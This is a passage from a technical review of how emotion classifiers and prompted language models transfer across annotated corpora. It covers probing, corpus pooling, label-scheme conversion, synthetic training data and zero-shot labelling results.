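Part of the difference arises because the keyword-rich texts are easier to classify. Native probes are almost perfect on them, so a probe trained on other texts also has an easier task. The advantage of training on keyword-free texts shrinks when it is measured as a loss from the native score, to 5 or 6 points in the small models and between 0.4 and 2.2 points in the larger ones. With fewer than a hundred texts in each set, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

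The two sets differ in more than their emotion words. One person wrote all the keyword-free scenes and spread each emotion over three topics, whereas many crowd workers wrote the keyword-rich descriptions about events they chose. The better transfer could come from the more varied topics. In four of the six models, the internal representations also grouped the texts more by set than by emotion, but the probes still transferred fairly well.

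### Shared directions and different labels

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that language models represent emotions in much the same way across corpora, which makes the large losses in cross-corpus tests seem surprising. They first identified the directions in the internal representations along which emotions differed most, using neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. They then examined eight human-written datasets in several languages, including GoEmotions, CARER, German plays and Hindi short stories.

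For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues averaged the representations of all texts with that label and compared the result with the average for the rewritten sentences. The cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged between .83 and .94, depending on the model and on whether the texts were in English. But probes that used the shared directions labelled only 39 to 47% of the human-written texts correctly, which is above chance.

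Both findings can be true because averaging hides how much individual texts vary. Suppose that fearful texts score 1 on average along a fear direction and other texts score 0, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Given enough texts, averaging gives a very precise estimate of the direction. But if half the texts are fearful and the scores are normally distributed, even the best threshold classifies only about 60% of them correctly.

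Even if individual texts varied much less, a shared direction would not determine how far along it a text must be to receive a label. Öhman and Koufakou's fear heads ranked texts in nearly the same order but flagged very different numbers of them. The cut-off and whose emotion the label describes both depend on each corpus's annotators, and a model's internal direction for fear contains neither decision.

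Maheswaran and Desarkar measured how well directions transfer using a method that needs no threshold. They took pairs of texts, one with a given emotion and one without, and counted how often the text with the emotion scored higher along that emotion's direction. Directions from model-written texts did about as well on crowd-enVENT as directions from crowd-enVENT itself, ranking 86 to 97% of pairs correctly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

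On CARER's tweets, the directions from model-written texts ranked only 76 to 86% of pairs correctly. Directions from CARER itself did no better overall (68 to 87%), so the change of corpus doesn't explain the errors. Fine-tuned classifiers reach a macro-F1 of .91 on CARER, even though choosing among six labels is harder than ranking two texts. The classifiers may have learned cues that predict CARER's hashtag labels but aren't part of any general representation of emotion. The directions may also have done worse because each came from at most 200 examples, whereas hundreds of thousands of tweets are available for fine-tuning.

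A probe also can't show whether the model itself uses the information it finds. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models, following earlier work at Anthropic, where Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions. A probe that had only a tweet's eight scores along these directions could tell positive from negative tweets 89 to 91% of the time. They then removed the emotional part of each internal representation h while the model was classifying texts as positive or negative:

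h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the eight emotion directions, so QQᵀh is the part of h in that space. Removing this part lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models. Removing a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than 1 point, but also changed the representations much less. When Khan and colleagues made the two changes equally large, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews the extra drop was about 0.6 points, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models seem to use these directions far less than the probe's 89 to 91% might suggest.

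In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested whether the emotion scores were useful on a new corpus. They trained classifiers to correct the models' own sentiment judgements of tweets, with and without the eight emotion scores. On other tweets, the scores added 6.3 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. On Amazon reviews, they added only 0.5 points for the smaller model and lowered the larger model's accuracy by 0.3. Training on film reviews gave a different result for the smaller model, with the scores adding 1.0 point on film reviews and 1.6 on Amazon reviews. All of these tests concern sentiment, a coarser distinction than that between emotions such as fear and surprise.

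### When a cue is fair evidence

A funeral makes sadness more likely, so a classifier that ignored this would perform worse. Human readers use the same cue, and it misled all five who read about the proud funeral organiser in crowd-enVENT. A cue becomes a shortcut when its predictive strength comes from how a corpus was collected, or when a classifier relies on it despite better evidence in the same text.

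Suppose 20% of sad texts and 2% of other texts mention a death. A mention of death then multiplies the odds of sadness by ten. If a second corpus differs only in how common sadness is, the factor is still ten, and correcting the classifier for prevalence is enough.

Suppose a third corpus consists of comments on the news, where 2% of sad comments and 2% of all others mention a death. Mentioning a death is then no evidence of sadness, and correcting for prevalence won't help. The factor of ten came from asking people for the saddest events they could remember. The label scheme can also strengthen the link between a topic and an emotion. ISEAR has no label for pride, so a classifier can't learn from its descriptions of funerals that the organiser might be proud.

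Emotion words raise the same problem. "Happy" is strong evidence of joy in most texts, but a classifier that relies on the word alone will misclassify "I'm not happy" and "he was happy that I lost."

Classifiers may even need topic information, as they can when predicting appraisals. In Wegge and Klinger's study, appraisal classifiers had an average F1 of 66 on unseen topics, which fell to 57 with word removal and to 51 with gradient reversal. The appraisals include whether the writer could control the event, and readers can often judge this only from what happened. Descriptions of Covid-related events, for instance, tended to be labelled as involving circumstances beyond anyone's control.

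Withholding a topic can't separate fair evidence from a shortcut, because the classifier loses both. A better test would keep the topic fixed and vary the emotion, for example with descriptions of funerals by people who were sad, proud or relieved. A good classifier might treat the word "funeral" as evidence of sadness but would change its answer when the rest of the text indicated another emotion. Keeman's scenes allow a related test because they vary the topic within an emotion. The grief scenes, for example, include bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Keeman tested whether scenes with the same emotion but different topics had more similar representations than scenes with different emotions. None of 48 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but with four scenes for each combination of emotion and topic, the test had only a 20 to 40% chance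 of detecting differences of the size observed. Keeman estimates that a proper test would need about three times as many scenes.

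## Training on several corpora and adapting to a new one

Another way to learn why a classifier fails on a new corpus is to change its training and see what helps. If training on a hundred labelled target texts recovers most of the lost performance, the classifier probably recognised the emotions already and only had to learn how the target's annotators label them. If recovery takes many thousands of texts from other corpora, the source corpus was probably too small or too narrow. These inferences are rough because a change in training usually alters several things at once.

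### Pooling with the target corpus included

Koufakou and colleagues merged the training texts of eleven English corpora, about 180,600 in total, under one label mapping. They trained the same small encoder on each corpus alone and on the whole pool, and tested both versions on each corpus's held-out texts. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Texts | Trained on own texts | Trained on the pool | Change |
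|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enISEAR | event descriptions | 1,000 | 48 | 67 | +19 |
| Stack Overflow | developers' comments | 4,800 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| WASSA-21 | essays reacting to news stories | 2,600 | 31 | 44 | +13 |
| GitHub | developers' comments | 1,700 | 44 | 56 | +12 |
| EmoEvent | tweets about events | 7,300 | 34 | 44 | +10 |
| GoodNewsEveryone | headlines | 5,000 | 22 | 31 | +9 |
| CARER (sample) | tweets | 62,500 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
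| TweetEval | tweets | 5,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Covid-worry | survey answers about the pandemic | 5,200 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 44,000 | 65 | 64 | −1 |
| Universal Joy (sample) | Facebook posts | 84,700 | 64 | 63 | −1 |

The gain on GoodNewsEveryone is uncertain. The native model scores 22% in this comparison but 26% elsewhere in the paper. With the higher figure, pooling adds 5 points, and Koufakou and colleagues highlighted only gains of more than 5.

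Corpus size explains much of the pattern. The six corpora that gained from pooling all have fewer than 8,000 texts, and the three with more than 40,000 gained nothing. On Stack Overflow, where fear and surprise are very rare, the native model had an F1 of zero for both, while the pooled model reached 66% for fear and 32% for surprise. Macro-F1 on this corpus averages over six emotions, so these two account for about 16 of the 18 points gained. The native model had too few training examples, and fear in tweets, Reddit comments and other texts was similar enough for the pooled model to learn from those instead.

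Too little training, rather than too few texts, may have limited the enISEAR model. Each model made two passes over its training texts in batches of eight, which gives about 200 weight updates for enISEAR and about 45,000 for the pool. The enISEAR model's 48% is roughly what Troiano and colleagues got in 2019 from a bag-of-words classifier trained on ISEAR, so the encoder may have barely begun to learn the task.

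Results from models trained on a single corpus also suggest that some native models were weak. A model trained only on GoEmotions matched the native model on EmoEvent, at 34%, and beat the native model on WASSA-21 by 7 points. More than half of the 13-point gain on WASSA-21 therefore didn't require any WASSA-21 texts.

But more data doesn't always help a small corpus. Covid-worry has only 5,200 texts and a native score of 46%, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet pooling added nothing. Its writers chose one emotion from a list that included anxiety, desire and relaxation, and most often chose anxiety. Koufakou and colleagues counted anxiety as fear, but concluded that the corpus's emotions did not map well onto those of the other corpora. Additional texts seem to help only where the other corpora use a label similarly, though Covid-worry is a single case. TweetEval, the other small corpus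 that did not gain, already scored 80%.

Bostan and Klinger (2018) concluded that pooling never beat training on a selection of corpora, but their pools left out the target corpus, so their conclusion doesn't contradict these results.

### One shared output or one per corpus

If annotators use the same label differently, a pooled model with a single output for that label can only learn a compromise between those uses. Öhman and Koufakou tested this by training two pooled models on GoEmotions, XED and BRIGHTER, one in which labels with the same name shared an output and one in which each corpus had its own outputs on a shared encoder. The table gives macro-F1 over all of each corpus's labels, with thresholds chosen per corpus.

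| Training | BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | XED |
|---|---|---|---|
| native model | .713 | .468 | .598 |
| pooled, shared outputs | .672 | .418 | .591 |
| pooled, separate outputs | .715 | .432 | .595 |

For BRIGHTER, sharing outputs lowered the score by about 4 points, and using separate outputs removed the whole loss. Conflicting labels would produce this result, because BRIGHTER supplied only about 4% of the training texts and shared outputs would mostly follow the other two corpora's labels. A difference in label frequency is a less likely cause, because the separate thresholds would largely have corrected for it.

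On GoEmotions, separate outputs recovered only 1.4 of the 5 points lost, so most of the loss must have another cause. At most seven of the 28 GoEmotions labels occur in either of the other corpora, which also limits how much a conflict over shared labels could lower the average. As Öhman and Koufakou point out, pooling changes the mixture of texts and the weight of each corpus in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incompatible labels.

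No corpus gained noticeably from pooling, even with separate outputs. Adding about 65,000 texts from other corpora to BRIGHTER's 2,763 training texts raised its score by only .002, whereas corpora of similar size gained 9 to 18 points in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that BRIGHTER has no very rare label. Its least frequent label, anger, applies to 12% of the texts, while fear and surprise are very rare in EmoEvent and on Stack Overflow. Pooling may mainly help with emotions that the target corpus hardly contains.

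### A pooled model on an unseen corpus

A user with a new collection of texts usually has no labels to add to the pool. Klinger tested both situations with a general model trained on all the human-labelled corpora in the 2026 collection. The model has one encoder and separate sets of outputs for emotion categories, valence and arousal, appraisals, and emotion components. Each corpus trains only the outputs for which it has labels. The corpora share the emotion categories, so headlines and poems labelled with anger train the same output.

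On the corpora it was trained on, the general model does almost as well as the native models. Its macro-F1 averages .514 over 27 sets of human labels, compared with .523 for the native XLM-R models. It beats the native models on small appraisal corpora but does worse on the two corpora with emotion components. On average, then, pooling does not make category predictions more accurate, but it lets one model replace many.

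Klinger then left corpora out of the training data. The general model reached 69% of the native score on a left-out corpus, down from 89% when that corpus was included. A typical model trained on one other corpus reaches 54%, so pooling corpora recovers about a third of what the single-corpus model loses.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 69% and 89% come from validation data, while the 54% comes from test data. Klinger chose the native models' thresholds on validation data, which probably makes their scores there a little too high and would make the 69% slightly too low. Second, the 54% includes sources that a sensible user would avoid. A model trained on one corpus with the same kind of text reaches 65%, so the pool's advantage over a well-chosen source may be only about 4 points.

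A model trained on many other corpora loses 20 points on a target corpus when that corpus's labelled texts are left out of training. The other corpora include tweets, headlines, fiction, dialogues and event descriptions, so unfamiliar vocabulary seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. The target's labelled texts may teach the model how the annotators used each label, but they may also supply cues that are useless on other corpora, and leaving the texts out removes both. Continuing the encoder's pre-training on the target's unlabelled texts would help to separate these effects, because the model would become familiar with the language without seeing any labels.

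The general model also does much worse on texts from outside the collection. Its macro-F1 fell from .514 to .35 on 300 newly annotated texts from Klinger's case studies, which range from novels to drug reviews. These texts have no native model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall is due to harder texts.

### A few labelled target texts

Labelling a few hundred target texts is often affordable. Demszky and colleagues tested how much more a model benefits from such a sample if it has already been trained on GoEmotions. They used nine corpora from Bostan and Klinger's collection and discussed ISEAR, EmoInt and Emotion-Stimulus in detail. For each corpus, they trained on 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 texts, or on 80% of the corpus, and tested on the rest, using ten random splits for each size.

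They compared three ways of training BERT:

1. training it only on the target texts;
2. training it on GoEmotions first, replacing the output layer, and training only the new layer on the target texts;
3. doing the same but letting the target texts change the whole model.

With 100 or 200 target texts, both versions trained on GoEmotions did significantly better on all three corpora than BERT trained on the target alone. The fully fine-tuned version kept a significant advantage with up to 1,000 texts, but the advantage disappeared with 80% of the corpus.

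Demszky and colleagues concluded from their transfer experiments that GoEmotions generalises well to other domains and label schemes. The experiments measure how reusable the encoder is after retraining, not how well a GoEmotions classifier labels a new corpus. GoEmotions has 28 outputs and ISEAR has seven, including shame and guilt, so they had to replace the original output layer. This removed the weights that turned the encoder's representation into a decision about fear, and the model learned a new rule from ISEAR's labels.

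This experiment cannot detect some of the labelling differences that matter most for direct transfer, because it discards the label names along with the output layer. If "fear" and "joy" had been swapped throughout GoEmotions before training, the results would be the same, but a classifier trained on the swapped labels and applied directly to ISEAR would label descriptions of fear as joy.

The result still helps explain the cause of a gap. The second method trains only a linear layer on the target texts, yet it beat ordinary BERT with 100 examples, or about 14 for each of ISEAR's seven emotions. The representation learned from Reddit comments must therefore already separate emotions in self-reports and tweets fairly well. The advantage disappeared with more target data, which suggests that GoEmotions mostly taught the model things it could also have learned from the target.

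Short training may exaggerate the benefit of training on GoEmotions first, as it may have done for enISEAR. Every model made three passes over the target texts in batches of 16, which gives only 21 updates with 100 texts, compared with about 190 with 1,000 texts and 1,150 with 80% of ISEAR. Ordinary BERT had to learn emotion recognition in those 21 updates, while the other models had already been trained on GoEmotions. More passes over the same 100 texts would show how much of the advantage comes from the additional examples.

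*Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ISEAR experiment and reported a micro-F1 of nearly 90%, compared with about 60% in the original. This is hard to believe, since Klinger's models trained on ISEAR score about 75%. If the measure gave credit for correctly leaving a label unassigned, a model that never assigned any emotion would score 86%, because each text has only one of the seven labels.

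Wang and colleagues also reversed the direction, training BERT on CARER's tweets and then on GoEmotions, where it reached a macro-F1 of .474. They call this an improvement over the .46 that Demszky and colleagues had reported, but their own BERT model scored .490 when trained on GoEmotions alone. They repeated the comparison on three versions of GoEmotions with extra texts for rare emotions, and training on CARER first changed the scores by −.011, −.006 and +.001. GoEmotions has more than 43,000 training comments, so the lack of a benefit fits Demszky and colleagues' finding that prior training stops helping once the target has enough texts of its own.

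### Converting between label schemes

Pooling normally requires a table that maps every corpus's labels to a common set. Corpus fusion, an approach from 2016, instead keeps two schemes and uses integer programming to make their predictions agree. In a simple version, one classifier labels a text as joy or sadness and another, trained on a different corpus, labels it as pride or shame. Each label has a variable x that is 1 if chosen and 0 if not. The program maximises the sum of the chosen labels' log probabilities, subject to constraints such as

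x_joy + x_sadness = 1

x_pride + x_shame = 1

x_joy + x_shame ≤ 1

x_sadness + x_pride ≤ 1

Suppose the first classifier gives joy .55 and sadness .45, while the second gives pride .10 and shame .90. Only two pairs are permitted, joy with pride and sadness with shame. Multiplying the probabilities gives .055 for the first pair and .405 for the second, so the program chooses sadness and shame. The first classifier rated joy slightly above sadness, but the second rated shame far above pride. The researcher still has to decide which labels are compatible, and at least one of the classifiers is applied to texts from outside its own corpus.

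Emotion embeddings avoid most of these hand-written rules by learning a common space for all label schemes. Buechel, Modersohn and Hahn (2021), in *Towards Label-Agnostic Emotion Embeddings*, introduced the method, and Buechel and Hahn (2023), in *Emotion Embeddings*, extended it to images of faces. An emotion embedding is a list of 100 numbers that represents an emotion independently of the labels used to describe it. The method has three components:

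- a label encoder g converts a label or set of ratings into an embedding;
- a label decoder h converts an embedding into labels of a particular scheme;
- a text encoder f converts a text into an embedding.

Training starts without texts, using items that people have rated under two schemes. English speakers have rated the word "rollercoaster", for example, at 8.1 out of 9 for arousal, and at 3.4 out of 5 for joy and 2.8 for fear. If y₁ and y₂ are the two sets of ratings for one item, the label encoders and decoders learn to satisfy three requirements:

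h₂(g₁(y₁)) ≈ y₂ and h₁(g₂(y₂)) ≈ y₁

h₁(g₁(y₁)) ≈ y₁ and h₂(g₂(y₂)) ≈ y₂

g₁(y₁) ≈ g₂(y₂)

The first requires correct conversion between schemes, the second requires each scheme's ratings to be recoverable after they are mapped into the space, and the third requires both sets of ratings to map to the same point.

In the second stage, the researcher keeps the decoders fixed and trains a text encoder, such as BERT, on a labelled corpus to produce embeddings from which the fixed decoder can recover the corpus's labels. So that the other decoders work too, the label encoder and decoder convert each training label to a second scheme, and the text encoder also learns to predict this generated label. A model trained on a corpus labelled only for valence, arousal and dominance can then predict joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust.

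Buechel and Hahn tested this on EmoBank, which has ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, and AffectiveText, which has ratings of five emotions. For comparison, they trained an ordinary BERT model on one corpus and used a separate network to convert its predictions to the other corpus's rating scheme. The scores are Pearson correlations.

| Tested on | Ordinary BERT, same corpus | Embeddings, same corpus | Ordinary BERT with converter, other corpus | Embeddings, other corpus |
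|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank | .63 | .63 | .37 | .40 |
| AffectiveText | .75 | .76 | .57 | .57 |

The embeddings do about as well as BERT with a converter, so their benefit is mainly practical. One text encoder can serve several label schemes, and each new scheme needs only one decoder instead of a converter for every pair of schemes. The generated labels are essential for this, because without them the average score for transfer between the two corpora falls from .48 to .37.

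The model with embeddings keeps 63% of its same-corpus score on EmoBank and 75% on AffectiveText. Changing the label scheme is probably not the main cause of these losses. In separate tests on single words, where the kind of text stayed the same, the average correlation fell only from .81 to .75 when the training and test sets used different schemes. Converting the human ratings of English words from one scheme to the other gave correlations of .87 to .88. The comparison is imperfect because valence and fear may relate differently in headlines than in single words.

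The 75% for AffectiveText may also be too high. Unless Buechel and Hahn removed the headlines that EmoBank shares with AffectiveText, the EmoBank model's training data included some of the test headlines, with ratings of valence and arousal.

Training on both corpora's human labels brought little benefit. Buechel and colleagues compared a model trained on both corpora with separate models for each. Joint training lowered the correlation from .630 to .619 on EmoBank and raised it from .746 to .755 on AffectiveText. In Buechel and Hahn's later experiments, replacing the generated labels with the other corpus's human labels lowered the average for texts from .69 to .68.

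The method also assumes that equivalent labels mean the same thing in every corpus. All corpora with the same label scheme use the same decoder, and Buechel and Hahn trained the decoders for "joy" and "happiness" in different schemes to point in similar directions in the embedding space. The embeddings can therefore translate between fear ratings and valence ratings, but they can't correct for differences in how two teams label surprise.

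### Synthetic training texts

When a corpus has too few examples of an emotion, a language model can write more. Wang and colleagues tried a modest version of this, producing five altered copies of every GoEmotions comment labelled grief, pride, nervousness or relief. Macro-F1 rose from .49 to between .51 and .52, depending on how they altered the comments. Applying one of the methods to all comments lowered it to .44. But in an earlier run they had reached .51 without any new texts, by training BERT for up to ten passes instead of four. The altered copies may therefore have helped partly because the model trained more on rare labels.

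Shvets (2025), in *Emo Pillars*, generated a training corpus with the language model Mistral-7B. From plot summaries of films, books and television shows, the model identified the characters and generated things they might say while feeling each of GoEmotions' 28 labels. It then scored how strongly each text expressed other emotions, from 0 to 1, and Shvets kept the emotions that scored above .3. Using about 2,000 plots, with an average of 15 characters each, helped to avoid the repetitive texts that language models tend to produce. The corpus contains 300,000 short texts, and Mistral also generated a description of the situation for 100,000 of them.

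Encoders trained on the synthetic texts that Shvets generated with Mistral reached a macro-F1 of about .80 on held-out synthetic texts but only .28 on GoEmotions. Demszky and colleagues got .46 with a BERT model trained on GoEmotions itself, so the transfer ratio is about 61%, similar to what Klinger found between human-labelled corpora. Shvets had given Mistral GoEmotions' list of emotions and their definitions, so sharing a label scheme was not enough to make the two corpora interchangeable.

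Part of the loss comes from assigning too many labels. The synthetic texts have 3.2 labels on average, compared with about 1.2 in GoEmotions. The RoBERTa model trained on them had a recall of .45 on GoEmotions but a precision of only .25. Some of the extra labels may be reasonable readings that GoEmotions' annotators did not choose, as Shvets suggests. Higher thresholds might recover some of the F1, but the model also missed more than half of the labels it should have assigned.

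After further training on GoEmotions, the RoBERTa model reached .55, which Shvets describes as the best result on the corpus at the time. This is an in-corpus score, so it shows that synthetic texts can be a useful first stage of training but doesn't show that they can replace the target's labels. The size of the benefit is unclear because Shvets used the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, whereas Demszky and colleagues used the smaller base version of BERT. Training the large models on GoEmotions alone would separate the effect of the synthetic texts from that of the larger encoder.

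Shvets also had Mistral rewrite 100,000 texts to make the emotion less explicit. "I'm really scared right now. I don't know what to do" became "I'm not sure what to do." A RoBERTa model trained on the rewritten texts did better on other rewritten texts than one trained on the originals (.69 against .65), but worse on GoEmotions (.22 against .28). Keeman found the opposite with probes, which transferred better when trained without emotion words. GoEmotions comments often contain words such as "thanks" and "scared", which gives an advantage to a model that has learned to rely on them. The model trained on the original texts also had about three times as many examples, which may account for some of the difference.

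## Prompted large language models on many corpora

Shvets used a language model to write training texts. A researcher can also skip training and prompt a language model to label the texts. Such a model has no source corpus, so its transfer ratio means something different from an encoder's.

An encoder trained on tweets may fail on headlines because it has seen little headline text or because the headline annotators used "surprise" differently. Unfamiliar language is a much smaller problem for a large language model, whose training data include tweets, headlines and novels. If it scores below the native model, this is most likely because it applies a label differently than the corpus's annotators did. The native model may also have an unfair advantage, because it can learn dataset-specific cues that a prompted model cannot.

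### Prompts based on natural language inference

Early zero-shot classifiers used natural language inference, a task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The text is the premise, and each label becomes a hypothesis such as "This text expresses joy". The classifier assigns the label whose hypothesis is most likely to follow from the text.

Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024), in *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification*, tested six models with seven kinds of hypothesis on corpora in 18 languages. Some hypotheses named the emotion, while others used synonyms or a dictionary definition. Macro-F1 ranged from .03 to .5, depending on the model, the hypothesis and the language. Piccolo and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Plaza-del-Arco and others, who found that no formulation worked best on every corpus, so a user without labelled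 texts had no good way to choose one.

The first chat models were not much better. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (Pajón-Sanmartín, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 50% on six emotions for prompted models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3, compared with at least 80% for fine-tuned ones. The prompted models reached 80% only when choosing between two categories.

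### Open-weight models on 39 test sets

More recent models do as well as native encoders on the most common emotions. Klinger compared eight prompted open-weight models with the native XLM-R models on all 39 views with emotion categories. On anger, fear, joy and sadness, Llama 3.3 70B had an average macro-F1 of .65, against .63 for the native models, and it scored higher on 25 of the views. The other two large models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B, scored .62 and .59, and five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between .57 and .62.

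Llama 3.3 70B's lead of 25 to 14 is too small to show that it is better. If the two approaches were equally good and the 39 results were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Even a draw would be a strong result for a model that used no labels from any of these corpora.

On all the labels that a corpus shares with Klinger's common set, the three large models reach a median of 89 to 92% of the native score, and the smaller ones reach 80 to 86%. A typical encoder trained on one other corpus reaches 54%, and Klinger's pooled encoder reaches 69% on a corpus left out of its training. So a user without labelled texts loses much less of the native score by prompting a language model than by using an encoder trained on other corpora.

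The drawback is speed. Llama 3.3 70B labels about 6 texts per second on four A100 graphics processors, so a million texts would take nearly two days. Klinger's pooled encoder would label them in about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

All eight of Klinger's models are smaller than the best models available in late 2026, so a stronger model might do better. But size made little difference among the eight. On all shared labels, the three large models scored only 2 to 3 points higher than the best small model, Qwen3 8B.

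### What a label name leaves out

The prompted models fall furthest behind the native models on three labels, with F1 lower by .17 to .26 for "no emotion", .05 to .12 for trust and .07 to .08 for surprise. Klinger attributes this to differences in what corpora count as surprise or as no emotion, and writes that "a prompt hardly conveys this".

A prompt usually gives only the names of the permitted labels, but the labels in a corpus also depend on the other options annotators had, their instructions and the rule for combining their answers. In the grouped version of GoEmotions, surprise includes curiosity and confusion. In BRIGHTER, an unexpected event is enough for the label. In a corpus of app reviews, surprise covers the complaint "In Truecaller there is no video calling option". A native model can learn its corpus's convention from examples. A model given only the word "surprise" must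 apply one reading to all three corpora, so it cannot match them all.

Some annotation conventions can't be included in a prompt because nobody wrote them down. XED's annotators had minimal instructions, so what they counted as "surprise" is recorded only in their labels.

The "no emotion" label raises the same problem in a simpler form, because annotators must decide how much feeling is too little to count. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four language models only the names of GoEmotions' 28 labels and collected 40 answers for each of 2,000 comments. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B chose neutral 12 to 14 percentage points less often than the human raters did, disapproval 16 to 27 points more often, and annoyance about 10 points more often. Qwen3-8B instead chose neutral 16 points more often than the raters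 did. Two users with the same texts and prompt but different models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how emotional Reddit is.

Inoshita and colleagues also measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from the raters', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The prompted models scored between .45 and .59, and a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions scored .30. The gap was wider on comments where all the raters agreed (.31 to .56 for the prompted models and .10 for RoBERTa), so ambiguous comments can't explain it. But RoBERTa had probably trained on many of the test comments, which may have given it an unfair advantage. Its training set contains about three quarters of GoEmotions, and Inoshita and colleagues appear to have drawn their 2,000 comments from the whole corpus.

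### Newer models on four emotions

Piccolo and colleagues compared newer systems with native encoders in November 2026. They tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B, and three decision models, which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer instead of text. One of these, OpenAI Decisions, runs on GPT-6 Luna. The task was to choose among joy, sadness, anger and fear in ten datasets. The table gives macro-F1.

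| System | Average of ten datasets | GoEmotions | BRIGHTER (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | .708 | .598 | .845 |
| OpenAI Decisions (decision model) | .707 | .573 | .839 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .706 | .563 | .854 |
| Strands Decider 2B (decision model) | .669 | .651 | .757 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .571 | .588 | .480 |
| native encoder | .717 | .778 | .712 |
| same encoder, trained on another dataset | .553 | .517 | .560 |

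On average, the three best zero-shot systems score about one point below the native encoder and 15 points above the same encoder trained on another dataset. Their lead in transfer is only 8 to 9 points over a second encoder, XLM-EMO, which had already been trained on real emotion data.

Results on individual datasets differ widely from the average, in both directions. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, Jev could plausibly score anywhere from 22 points below the native encoder to 20 points above it. The extremes in their data are GoEmotions and BRIGHTER.

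On GoEmotions, most of the errors concern joy. Jev labelled 306 of 2,034 joyful comments as anger and 169 as sadness, while the native encoder made these mistakes 126 and 40 times. "Joy" in this version of the corpus includes every positive emotion, among them approval. A comment such as "Good, I hope they fine him" (an invented example) could count as approval and therefore as joy, although most people would call it angry. The prompt described joy as including happiness, enthusiasm, amusement, affection and appreciation, but not approval. Piccolo and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but unproven, because GoEmotions is also by far their largest dataset, with 24,802 training texts, and a large training set helps the native encoder regardless of how joy is defined.

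The best zero-shot systems beat the native encoder by 13 to 14 points on the German part of BRIGHTER, where the encoder had only 1,388 training texts. The small training set can't fully explain the gap, since the zero-shot systems had no significant advantage on two Italian datasets of similar size.

Near-parity on four emotions is consistent with the larger gaps Klinger found elsewhere. Piccolo and colleagues kept only texts with exactly one of the four emotions, so the systems never had to decide whether a text expressed any emotion, the task on which prompted models do worst.

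One model's scores show the effect of this selection. GPT-6 Luna scored .784 on Piccolo and colleagues' version of the English SemEval-2018 tweets, but .507 in *Emo-Jev* (Zhang and Yu, 2026), which used all eleven labels and all the test tweets from the same corpus. The best of the six systems in that comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored .526. Zhang and Yu trained no native model, so their figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the corpus.

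Decision models have a practical advantage for work across corpora over models that output only a label such as "joy", because they provide the probabilities that recalibration and new thresholds require. The probabilities from the three decision models were also fairly accurate. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the native encoders and 20 to 23 for the transferred ones.

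### Sensitivity to wording

The best current systems are largely insensitive to prompt wording, unlike the earlier classifiers. Piccolo and colleagues worded the question in four ways and changed the order of the answer options each time. The macro-F1 of Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna had a standard deviation of only about one point across these versions. Repeating the same prompt changed GPT-6 Luna's score as much as rewording it did.

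Small models can still be unstable. The standard deviation for Qwen3.5-2B was 7 points, and on one Italian dataset its best and worst prompts differed by 31 points. The model chose the first answer listed about 36% of the time, when 25% would be expected. Instructions in the language of the texts raised its score by 6 points on German, Spanish and French, whereas Bareiß and colleagues found that English prompts worked as well or better for their older models.

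If four wordings of a question produce nearly the same labels, a fifth is unlikely to bring the model closer to a corpus's labelling convention. The prompt would have to contain new information to do that.

### Definitions, examples and step-by-step reasoning

The obvious information to add is whatever the annotators had. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, did this for 1,090 sentences from app reviews, labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions and neutral. They tested three prompts:

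1. the definitions and rules from the annotation guidelines;
2. the same, plus the guidelines' own examples;
3. the same again, plus up to five labelled sentences per emotion from the training data.

All ten language models did best with one of the two prompts that contained examples. Four of the smaller models did best with only the guidelines' examples, so more examples are not always better. Even the simplest prompt included definitions, so the experiment doesn't show how much definitions help compared with label names alone.

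Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest macro-F1, .642, followed by GPT-5.2 with .577 and Claude Opus 4.6 with .544. The best native encoder scored .450, but the encoders had fewer than 900 training sentences, and only 27 sentences in the whole corpus express anger. When Motger and colleagues added synthetic reviews for the rarer emotions and gave those emotions more weight in training, their best multi-label encoder improved from .387 to .591. The prompted models thus scored higher mainly because the native encoders had too little training data.

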